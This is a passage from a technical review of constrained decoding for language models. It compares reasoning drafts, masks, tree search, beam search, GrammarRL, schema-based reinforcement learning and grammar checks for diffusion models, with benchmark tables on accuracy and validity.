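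*Thinking Before Constraining* also reports a large lead over CRANE on GSM-Symbolic, for example 77% against 45% for Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, but these scores aren't comparable. The In-Writing experiment added an instruction to the prompt, and its authors graded the formulas by hand, treating different kinds of division and rounding as equivalent. The CRANE scores came from the original CRANE paper, where a program checked whether the formulas were equal.

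In later work on masks with matched prompts, Nguyen and colleagues compared three arrangements, each with a mask on the final record. In the two-call version, a 32-billion-parameter model wrote the record. The table shows averages over nine models with up to 9 billion parameters each. In the last row, Last Letter uses eight names instead of four.

| Test | Reasoning field | Free text, then trigger | Two calls |
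|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 81.2% | 85.0% | 83.5% |
| Last Letter, four names | 48.6% | 72.1% | 71.5% |
| Last Letter, eight names | 25.0% | 38.6% | 37.8% |

The reasoning field did worst on all three tests. But the prompts differed, and a few models that scored near zero account for much of the gap on Last Letter. Reasoning was also often shorter inside JSON than in free text. Qwen3.5-4B wrote 164 tokens per GSM8K problem with a reasoning field and 281 with free text, but its accuracy fell by only 1.2 points. On four-name Last Letter, Qwen3-1.7B's output fell from 157 tokens to 73, and its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 9.8%. For stronger models on easy problems, a reasoning field may well be enough.

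A mask can also steer the free text, for instance by making it start with "Let's think step by step". This raised Qwen3-1.7B's score on GSM8K from 75.8% to 77.7% but lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score on AIME 2026 competition problems from 62.2% to 55.6%.

### Models with a built-in reasoning mode

Many recent models write their reasoning in a separate block before replying. The software can leave that block unmasked and start the mask at the marker that closes it. *Constrained Tagging for Span Labeling* (2026) describes two ways this can go wrong. A model that is free to skip the block may answer directly, and software waiting for the closing marker would then leave the whole answer unmasked. To prevent this, the first step has to allow only the marker that opens the block or the start of a valid answer. The model may also use up its token budget while still reasoning and never answer, so the guarantee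 holds only if the model closes its reasoning.

In "The Format Tax", hidden reasoning recovered much of the accuracy lost to formatting. Reddy and colleagues argue that a separate draft works even better. On MATH-500, a small reasoning model scored 63.2% in free text and 51.2% when a mask constrained its final answer. When a second model read its draft and wrote the JSON record, the score was 62.6%. But the second model was an ordinary Qwen2.5-1.5B, which may be better at writing JSON. A fair test would use the same model to write the record in both cases.

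### Extra time and copying errors

A second call adds time but doesn't necessarily double it. Reddy and colleagues timed all of MATH-500 on one graphics processor. Adding a draft raised the time for Qwen2.5-7B from 1.57 to 1.78 minutes, or 13%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, the increase was 46%. Free text is quick to generate in batches, and the masked pass took most of the time. For a single reply, the user has to wait for the whole draft before the record begins.

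The more serious cost is that the record may not match the draft. Reddy and colleagues counted how often this happened on MATH-500:

| Model | Correct drafts | Correct drafts that gave a correct record | Wrong drafts that gave a correct record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 24.6% | 72.9% | 0.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 78.5% | 3.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 54.2% | 83.6% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.4% | 75.7% | 1.3% |

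The second pass almost never corrects a wrong draft, and it turns between a sixth and a quarter of the correct ones into wrong ones. This lowers the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy by about 17 points. The record also had to contain the steps, so the model could make new mistakes while rewriting them, and the trouble with backslashes may add to the losses.

Some copying errors come from the mask. In one In-Writing example, the reasoning ended with "$52,500" but the record contained `52`. If the answer field allowed only digits, the mask would have blocked the comma after 52, and the model then closed the field, so the record was valid at every step. In another example, the reasoning ended with 0 but the record contained 30, which a digits-only rule can't explain.

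### When is a draft a plan?

A draft that ends with "x is 14" settles everything that matters in a record with one answer, but a draft with a single result may settle very little of a longer document. For the invoice with folders, lamps and a chair, a draft that says only "the total is 107 euros" lets the model write the right total first, but the model still has to work out the other amounts as it writes the record. If the draft also lists every item with its amount, the model only has to copy in the second pass, so the schema can put the total first without harm.

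Even with a complete list of values, a model may misplace them in a deeply nested document. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models flat lists of 48 records, with all the values and the rules for grouping them, and asked for nested JSON. The models only had to work out where each record belonged. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place, mostly because it closed groups too early and wrote the remaining records outside them. Other models put whole records into the wrong group, which a grammar can't detect if it allows both groups.

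Two changes fixed this. Listing the records in the order of the final document nearly eliminated records in the wrong group. Writing out each record's full path (such as school, class and student) instead of nesting the records removed most of the errors with opening and closing groups. With both changes, three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters got every new test case right. An ordinary program can then turn the paths into nested JSON. A good plan therefore gives each value with its place, in the order the record needs them.

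A model that writes its draft without seeing the schema may also leave out a required field, and the mask then forces it to put something there in the second pass. Describing the schema in the first prompt avoids this, but may bring back part of the loss that comes with asking for a format.

Most experiments on drafts used records with a single answer, so they show that a draft can supply an answer but give little evidence about whether it can plan a document. The query plans tried for SQL are closer to a full plan, but the evidence that they improved accuracy was weak. Among Reddy and colleagues' tests, FOLIO is the most like a whole document, because its definitions, premises and conclusion must fit together. It also had the smallest average gain, less than 5 points.

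## Can search, training or another order of generation help?

A draft lets the model reason first, but the decoder still picks each token of the record without testing whether the finished record will serve its purpose. If a program can measure how close an output comes to the goal, the decoder can try several continuations and keep the best one. Training can also make a model better at writing within a grammar. A diffusion language model can fill in its output in any order, so it would not have to generate an invoice's total before its items.

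### Searching for the goal

Blocksworld is a standard planning puzzle in which a robot hand rearranges blocks by picking them up, putting them down, stacking them and unstacking them. Suppose blocks A and B are on the table and the goal is to put A on B. The plan `pickup A, stack A B` solves the puzzle. The plan `pickup A, putdown A` follows the rules but leaves both blocks where they started. A mask that enforces the rules has to allow it, and the model could repeat these two moves until it reached its token limit.

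*SEM-CTRL* (Albinhassan, Madhyastha and Russo, 2025) combines a stricter grammar with a search for the goal. The grammar attaches logical conditions to context-free rules. The rule for `pickup`, for example, requires that the hand is empty, the block is on the table and nothing is on top of it. A plain context-free grammar would accept `pickup A, pickup B`, although the hand can hold only one block. A logic solver checks the conditions for each candidate token.

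The search method is Monte Carlo tree search. After a partial output w, the software follows the allowed token v with the highest value of

$$Q(w,v) + \beta\, q(v \mid w)\, \frac{\sqrt{\sum_u N(w,u)}}{1+N(w,v)}.$$

Q is the average score of the complete outputs tried so far in which v follows w, and N is the number of those tries. q is the masked probability, and β sets how much the search explores. When the search reaches a new partial output, the software completes it greedily under the mask, scores the result and updates the averages.

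In an invented example, the model gives `putdown` a probability of 0.8 and `stack` 0.2 after `pickup A`. The first try used `putdown` and scored −2, and β is 1. The value of `putdown` is then −2 + 0.8 × 1/2 = −1.6. If the average for an untried token counts as zero, the value of `stack` is 0.2 × 1/1 = 0.2, so the second try uses `stack` and can reach the goal. Without the search, greedy decoding would pick `putdown` every time.

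The method depends on its scoring function, which gives 1 to a valid output that reaches the goal and otherwise subtracts an estimate of the remaining distance. For Blocksworld, this estimate comes from Pyperplan, a conventional planning program, with a penalty for long plans. Albinhassan and colleagues measured the contribution of each part on 50 puzzles:

| Method | Solved, Llama 1B | Solved, Llama 70B |
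|---|---|---|
| Greedy, mask enforces only the form of the actions | 0% | 30% |
| Greedy, mask also enforces the puzzle's rules | 6% | 40% |
| Best of many separate attempts, mask enforces the rules | 56% | 90% |
| Tree search, mask enforces only the form | 38% | 62% |
| Tree search, mask enforces the rules | 76% | 98% |

In the second row, every plan was valid, but 94% of the small model's plans failed to solve the puzzle. The third row uses the same scoring function to choose among up to 200 plans for the small model and 50 for the large one. Much of the improvement therefore comes from having a good scoring function, and the tree search adds to it.

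The grammar could also have required the goal, but Albinhassan and colleagues decided against this because they wanted one set of rules for all Blocksworld puzzles. Requiring the goal would probably not have replaced the search anyway. The hand can undo any move, so the goal remains reachable from every position, and the mask would only prevent the model from stopping before it reached the goal.

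On the full set of 600 puzzles, the search raised the 1-billion-parameter Llama model from 0% to 74.0% and the 70-billion-parameter model from 23.2% to 96.8%. Reasoning models from 2024 and 2025 scored 94.5% (o1-preview), 96.5% (DeepSeek-R1) and 98.5% (o4-mini), though the differences between the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and both DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini could be due to chance. With the search, Llama models of all sizes also solved every Sudoku and graph-colouring problem. The three reasoning models each solved only 75% of the graph-colouring problems, but judging by the percentages, there seem to have been only eight of these problems.

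The search had an advantage in these comparisons because the reasoning models had only a prompt, while the Llama models had machine-readable rules and a measure of distance to the goal. With the same information, a conventional planner could probably solve these puzzles without a language model. The search used fewer tokens (589 per puzzle for the 70-billion-parameter model, compared with 1,545 to 2,458 for the reasoning models), but checking the logical conditions took another 36 seconds per puzzle.

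Many tasks have no such scoring function. When Albinhassan and colleagues had models extract data from text into JSON, they had no way to score the values during generation, so they switched the search off and used an ordinary grammar. Every output parsed, as with XGrammar, but the researchers did not report whether the values were right. The invoice has the same problem. A program can check that the amounts add up to the total, but it can't check whether the customer ordered two lamps or three unless that number has already been extracted correctly from the message.

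### Beam search

Beam search ranks candidates by the model's own probabilities, so it needs no outside score. In the example where greedy choice led to "real disaster", a beam of two would keep both first words and then return "major success". This works only if the search compares the original probabilities. If they are rescaled at each step, "real disaster" still wins.

However, a probable output can still be wrong. For the equation 3(2x − 1) = 81, the model gave the wrong answer, 27, a higher probability than the correct answer, 14, so a wider beam would not help.

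Tuccio and colleagues compared greedy choice and beam search under the same grammars, using Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. The models translated English into glosses (written labels for the signs of a sign language), assigned scientific abstracts to a field and a subfield, and listed the people, organisations, places and other names in a text. The table gives averages over the three models on a scale from 0 to 100. BLEU measures overlap with a reference translation. The last column shows the same models after GrammarRL, the training method Tuccio and colleagues propose.

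| Task | Greedy | Beam search, three partial outputs | GrammarRL, then greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses (BLEU) | 52.7 | 56.2 | 67.0 |
| Subject classification (F1) | 43.5 | 45.1 | 48.2 |
| Names (F1) | 62.3 | 75.5 | 72.6 |

Beam search improved on greedy choice by about 6 points on average, mostly because of the names task, and required roughly three times as much generation.

### Training on outputs that fit the grammar

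GrammarRL aims to give greedy decoding the benefits of search by changing the model in advance. It uses reinforcement learning, which makes outputs with high rewards more likely, and needs example inputs but no correct answers. For each input x, the software generates three outputs by sampling under the mask and a fourth by beam search. An unchanged copy of the original model then scores each output y in two directions:

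$$R_{\text{direct}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\log p(y \mid x), \qquad R_{\text{reverse}} = \frac{1}{|x|}\log p(x \mid y).$$

Here |x| and |y| are the lengths of the input and output in tokens. The direct reward is high if the model assigns a high probability to the output given the input. The reverse reward is high if the model assigns a high probability to the original input given only the output and a suitable prompt. The software puts the two rewards on the same scale, and their weighted average is the total reward.

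The direct reward alone tends to favour generic outputs. An empty list of names may have a high probability, but the model can recover little of the text from it, so its reverse reward is low. Both rewards use probabilities from before masking, so an unlikely word that the mask forced, such as "disaster" after "real", still lowers the direct reward.

The training step compares each output's reward with the average of the other three. If the rewards are 2, 1, 1 and 0, the first output scores 1.33 above the average of the others, so training makes it more likely. The last scores 1.33 below, so training makes it less likely. A penalty keeps the model from drifting too far from the original. After training, the model picks the most likely token the mask allows at each step, which takes the usual amount of computation.

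GrammarRL beat greedy choice with the original model on every task and at every size, by 9.8 points on average. The largest gain was 22.8 points, on glosses with the smallest model. On the names task, beam search on the original model beat GrammarRL at all three sizes, by about 1 point for the two smaller models and 7 points for the largest (85.7 against 78.7).

Each reward could hurt performance when used alone. Training the largest model with only the reverse reward lowered its score on names from 75.2 to 59.7. The best mixture of rewards also differed between tasks, and a developer without labelled examples would have trouble finding it.

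Tuccio and colleagues also compared the smallest model with methods that draw ten weighted samples for each input, including sequential Monte Carlo. GrammarRL scored 55.4 on glosses, while weighted sampling reached at most 34.6, but weighted sampling scored higher on classification, at 44.2 to 40.0. A program produced this dataset's glosses from English text, which may make the input unusually easy to recover and so favor the reverse reward.

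Because the rewards come from the model itself, training can bring out what the model has already learned but can't add new facts. In the equation example, the direct reward would favour 27 over 14, and neither number would help much in recovering the equation. Training on such cases would probably reinforce the mistake. Each new grammar also requires a new training run, so the method is a poor fit for agents whose tools change with every request.

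### Rewarding validity

Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to follow schemas without a mask. They collected about 40,000 schemas and had the model write records for them. If the reward were 1 for a valid record and 0 for any other, a record missing one comma would score the same as nonsense, and the model would learn slowly. Their checker instead scores each record by the share of its tokens that are correct. If the record doesn't parse, the checker splits the text at the error and checks the rest. The model also learns to write comments between the fields about the record's structure, and the checker ignores these comments.

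This raised Llama-3.1-8B's success rate on new schemas from 36.5% to 79.7%, compared with 60.6% for ordinary training on example records. About a fifth of the records still failed, so training can't replace a mask where a guarantee matters. The test also included rules that appear only in the schema's text descriptions, such as encoding three given words in a certain way. An ordinary schema mask would not enforce these rules, but this training raised the success rate on them from 33.1% to 78.7%.

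The validity reward does not measure whether the content is useful. For most of the test schemas, any record that fits the schema passes, even if its values are meaningless. When Lu and colleagues tested question answering in JSON, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 95.9% to 90.9% on GSM8K and changed little on two sets of multiple-choice questions. Its score rose from 85.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500, but these figures look unreliable, because the same table gives the much stronger GPT-4o only 41.4%. On function calls in JSON, the model improved from 24.1% to 70.1%. It had scored 53.6% before training when it used its own tool-calling format, so part of the gain came from learning an unfamiliar format.

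### Filling in blanks in any order

A diffusion language model starts with a fixed number of blanks. At each step, it computes the probability of every token for all the blanks at once. The software fills some of the blanks, usually those where the model is most certain, and then runs the model again on the partly completed text. For the invoice, the model could write the amounts first and the total last, wherever the schema puts them. LuthorSQL also avoided writing left to right, but only for a fixed set of query parts, while a diffusion model can produce any kind of text.

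A prefix check no longer suffices, because there may be gaps to the left of a new token. The checker must determine whether all the gaps can be filled to produce an allowed string. Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025), in *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, built the first such check for grammars with nesting. For the partial program `int ▢ () { ▢ 2; }`, it looks for any allowed program that contains these pieces in this order. Generation can continue here because `int main() { return 2; }` is such a program. When no such program exists, the software rejects the latest token and asks the model for another. After 100 rejections, it fills the remaining gaps with arbitrary valid text.

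The table shows averages over four open diffusion models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. In the molecule task, the model had to write a chemical formula from a description.

| Task | Valid: unconstrained / constrained | Correct: unconstrained / constrained |
|---|---|---|
| C++ functions | 26.0% / 99.5% | 6.7% / 8.7% |
| JSON records | 59.6% / 100% | 32.3% / 37.1% |
| Molecules | 67.1% / 99.6% | 1.5% / 1.7% |

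Nearly all outputs became valid, but few of the repaired ones were correct. For C++, the models completed only 42% of the functions validly on their own, and the rest of the valid functions contained arbitrary filler. The check added a median of 0.1 seconds per output, but 7.8 seconds in the slowest setting.

Mündler and colleagues' check lets each gap hold any amount of text, but the model has a fixed number of blanks. *Lookahead-Then-Verify* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how this can lead to a dead end. Suppose a model writing C code has produced `for ( ▢ )`, with a single blank between the brackets. A `for` statement needs two semicolons there, which normally take at least two tokens. The check still accepts the closing bracket, and the model can't then finish the statement.

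The method fills the blanks before the newest token with the model's own guesses and passes the result to an ordinary parser. It accepts the token if at least one set of guesses gives a valid prefix. In a test on C++ code known to be completable, ten sets were enough in 98.1% of cases for the Dream model and 97.3% for LLaDA. The method therefore occasionally rejects a good token, but each token it accepts has at least one valid filling.

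### Several blanks at once

Filling several blanks in one step can also break the format, because the model fills each blank without regard to what it puts in the others. *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (Dang and Ermon, 2026) gives the example of a two-character number. Both `1.` and `.1` are valid, so a full stop is allowed in either position, but the model may put one in both and produce `..`, which is not a number.

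Suppose, as an invented example, that the first character is a full stop with probability 0.6 and a 1 with probability 0.4. For the second character, these probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3.

| Output | Model's probability | Local masking, left to right | Conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `..` | 0.42 | 0 | 0 |
| `1.` | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| `.1` | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.31 |
| `11` | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 |

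Masking the blanks from left to right produces only valid numbers, but it makes `.1` the most likely, the same bias as in ordinary language models. Greedy decoding with this mask would also return `.1`, although `1.` is more probable.

Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, find the most probable valid text instead. For each position and each state of the machine that describes the format, their program stores the highest probability of any text that leads there:

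$$W_i(s) = \max_{s',\,v}\; W_{i-1}(s')\, p_i(v), \quad \text{where token } v \text{ leads from } s' \text{ to } s.$$

At the end, it picks the best state from which the output can still become valid and traces the path backwards. It returns `1.` in the example. DRAGON, the 1975 speech recogniser, searched its network of sentences in much the same way.

Suresh and colleagues tested DINGO on GSM-Symbolic, where the answers are formulas. Averaged over four models, accuracy was 23.3% without a constraint, 28.0% with a left-to-right mask and 30.5% with DINGO. The shares of outputs that parsed were 46%, 77% and 100%, respectively. On JSON-Mode-Eval, every record fitted its schema with DINGO, compared with 15% to 87% without a constraint, but they did not check the values. DINGO added at most 3% to the time per output.

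Dang and Ermon's method can also sample from the conditioned distribution in the last column, using a backward calculation like the one for budget-aware masks. This calculation is intractable in general for left-to-right models. It is practical here because, within a single step, the model's prediction for one blank does not depend on what goes into the others. The sampling is exact only within that step, so the distribution of finished outputs may still differ from the exact conditioned distribution.

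The table shows greedy results for Dream, which has 7 billion parameters:

| Task | What the constraint requires | Unconstrained | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function calls, JSON | the function's schema | 63.9% | 71.5% |
| Function calls, Python format | the function's schema | 22.4% | 69.7% |
| Sudoku, 4 × 4 | the layout and the given digits | 36.4% | 92.4% |
| Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle | correct sums that end at the target | 53.6% | 100% |
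| Database queries (Spider) | SQL grammar, real tables and columns | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| GSM-Symbolic | the form of the formulas | 39.9% | 40.2% |

The perfect score on Countdown is expected because the constraint includes the goal. On Spider, 28% of the unconstrained queries broke the constraint, but enforcing it raised accuracy by only 0.3 points, so almost all of the queries that became valid must have been wrong. Function calls improved most in the Python format, where the model had apparently been choosing the right function but writing the call incorrectly.

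A simple version of the method raised the time per output from 24 to 52 seconds because it works through the positions one after another. Dang and Ermon reduced the extra time to 4% by repeatedly splitting the text in half and handling the halves in parallel. Neither their method nor DINGO can enforce unlimited nesting, because both rely on finite-state machines.

None of these experiments shows that filling in text out of order makes it more accurate. In the Python format, the constrained diffusion models scored 69.7% and 64.0% on the harder set of function calls. Two left-to-right models of similar size, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, scored 70.8% and 80.1% on the public leaderboard for the same test. The constraints mostly helped the diffusion models catch up. None of these studies ran a direct test, which would put the total before the items and give both kinds of model the same mask.

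### Long documents

None of the methods was tested on long documents. The diffusion experiments used outputs of 128 or about 256 tokens, and the tree search went about 256 tokens deep. GrammarRL's tasks required a translated sentence, a pair of labels or a short list of names. The schemas in Lu and colleagues' collection average over 35,000 characters, but a short record can fit a long schema.

The tree search scores only complete outputs, so long ones would take a lot of computation. With the 1-billion-parameter model, the search needed an average of 71 complete plans to solve a Blocksworld puzzle. At that rate, a 5,000-token document could require generating about 355,000 tokens, minus whatever the software can reuse from earlier tries. Training the model on the puzzles beforehand reduced the average to 13 plans, which would still mean 65,000 tokens. For diffusion models, the developer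 has to set the number of blanks in advance. Some systems divide a longer text into blocks and fill them from left to right. DINGO then finds the best text only within each block, so an early block can still commit the model to a poor continuation.
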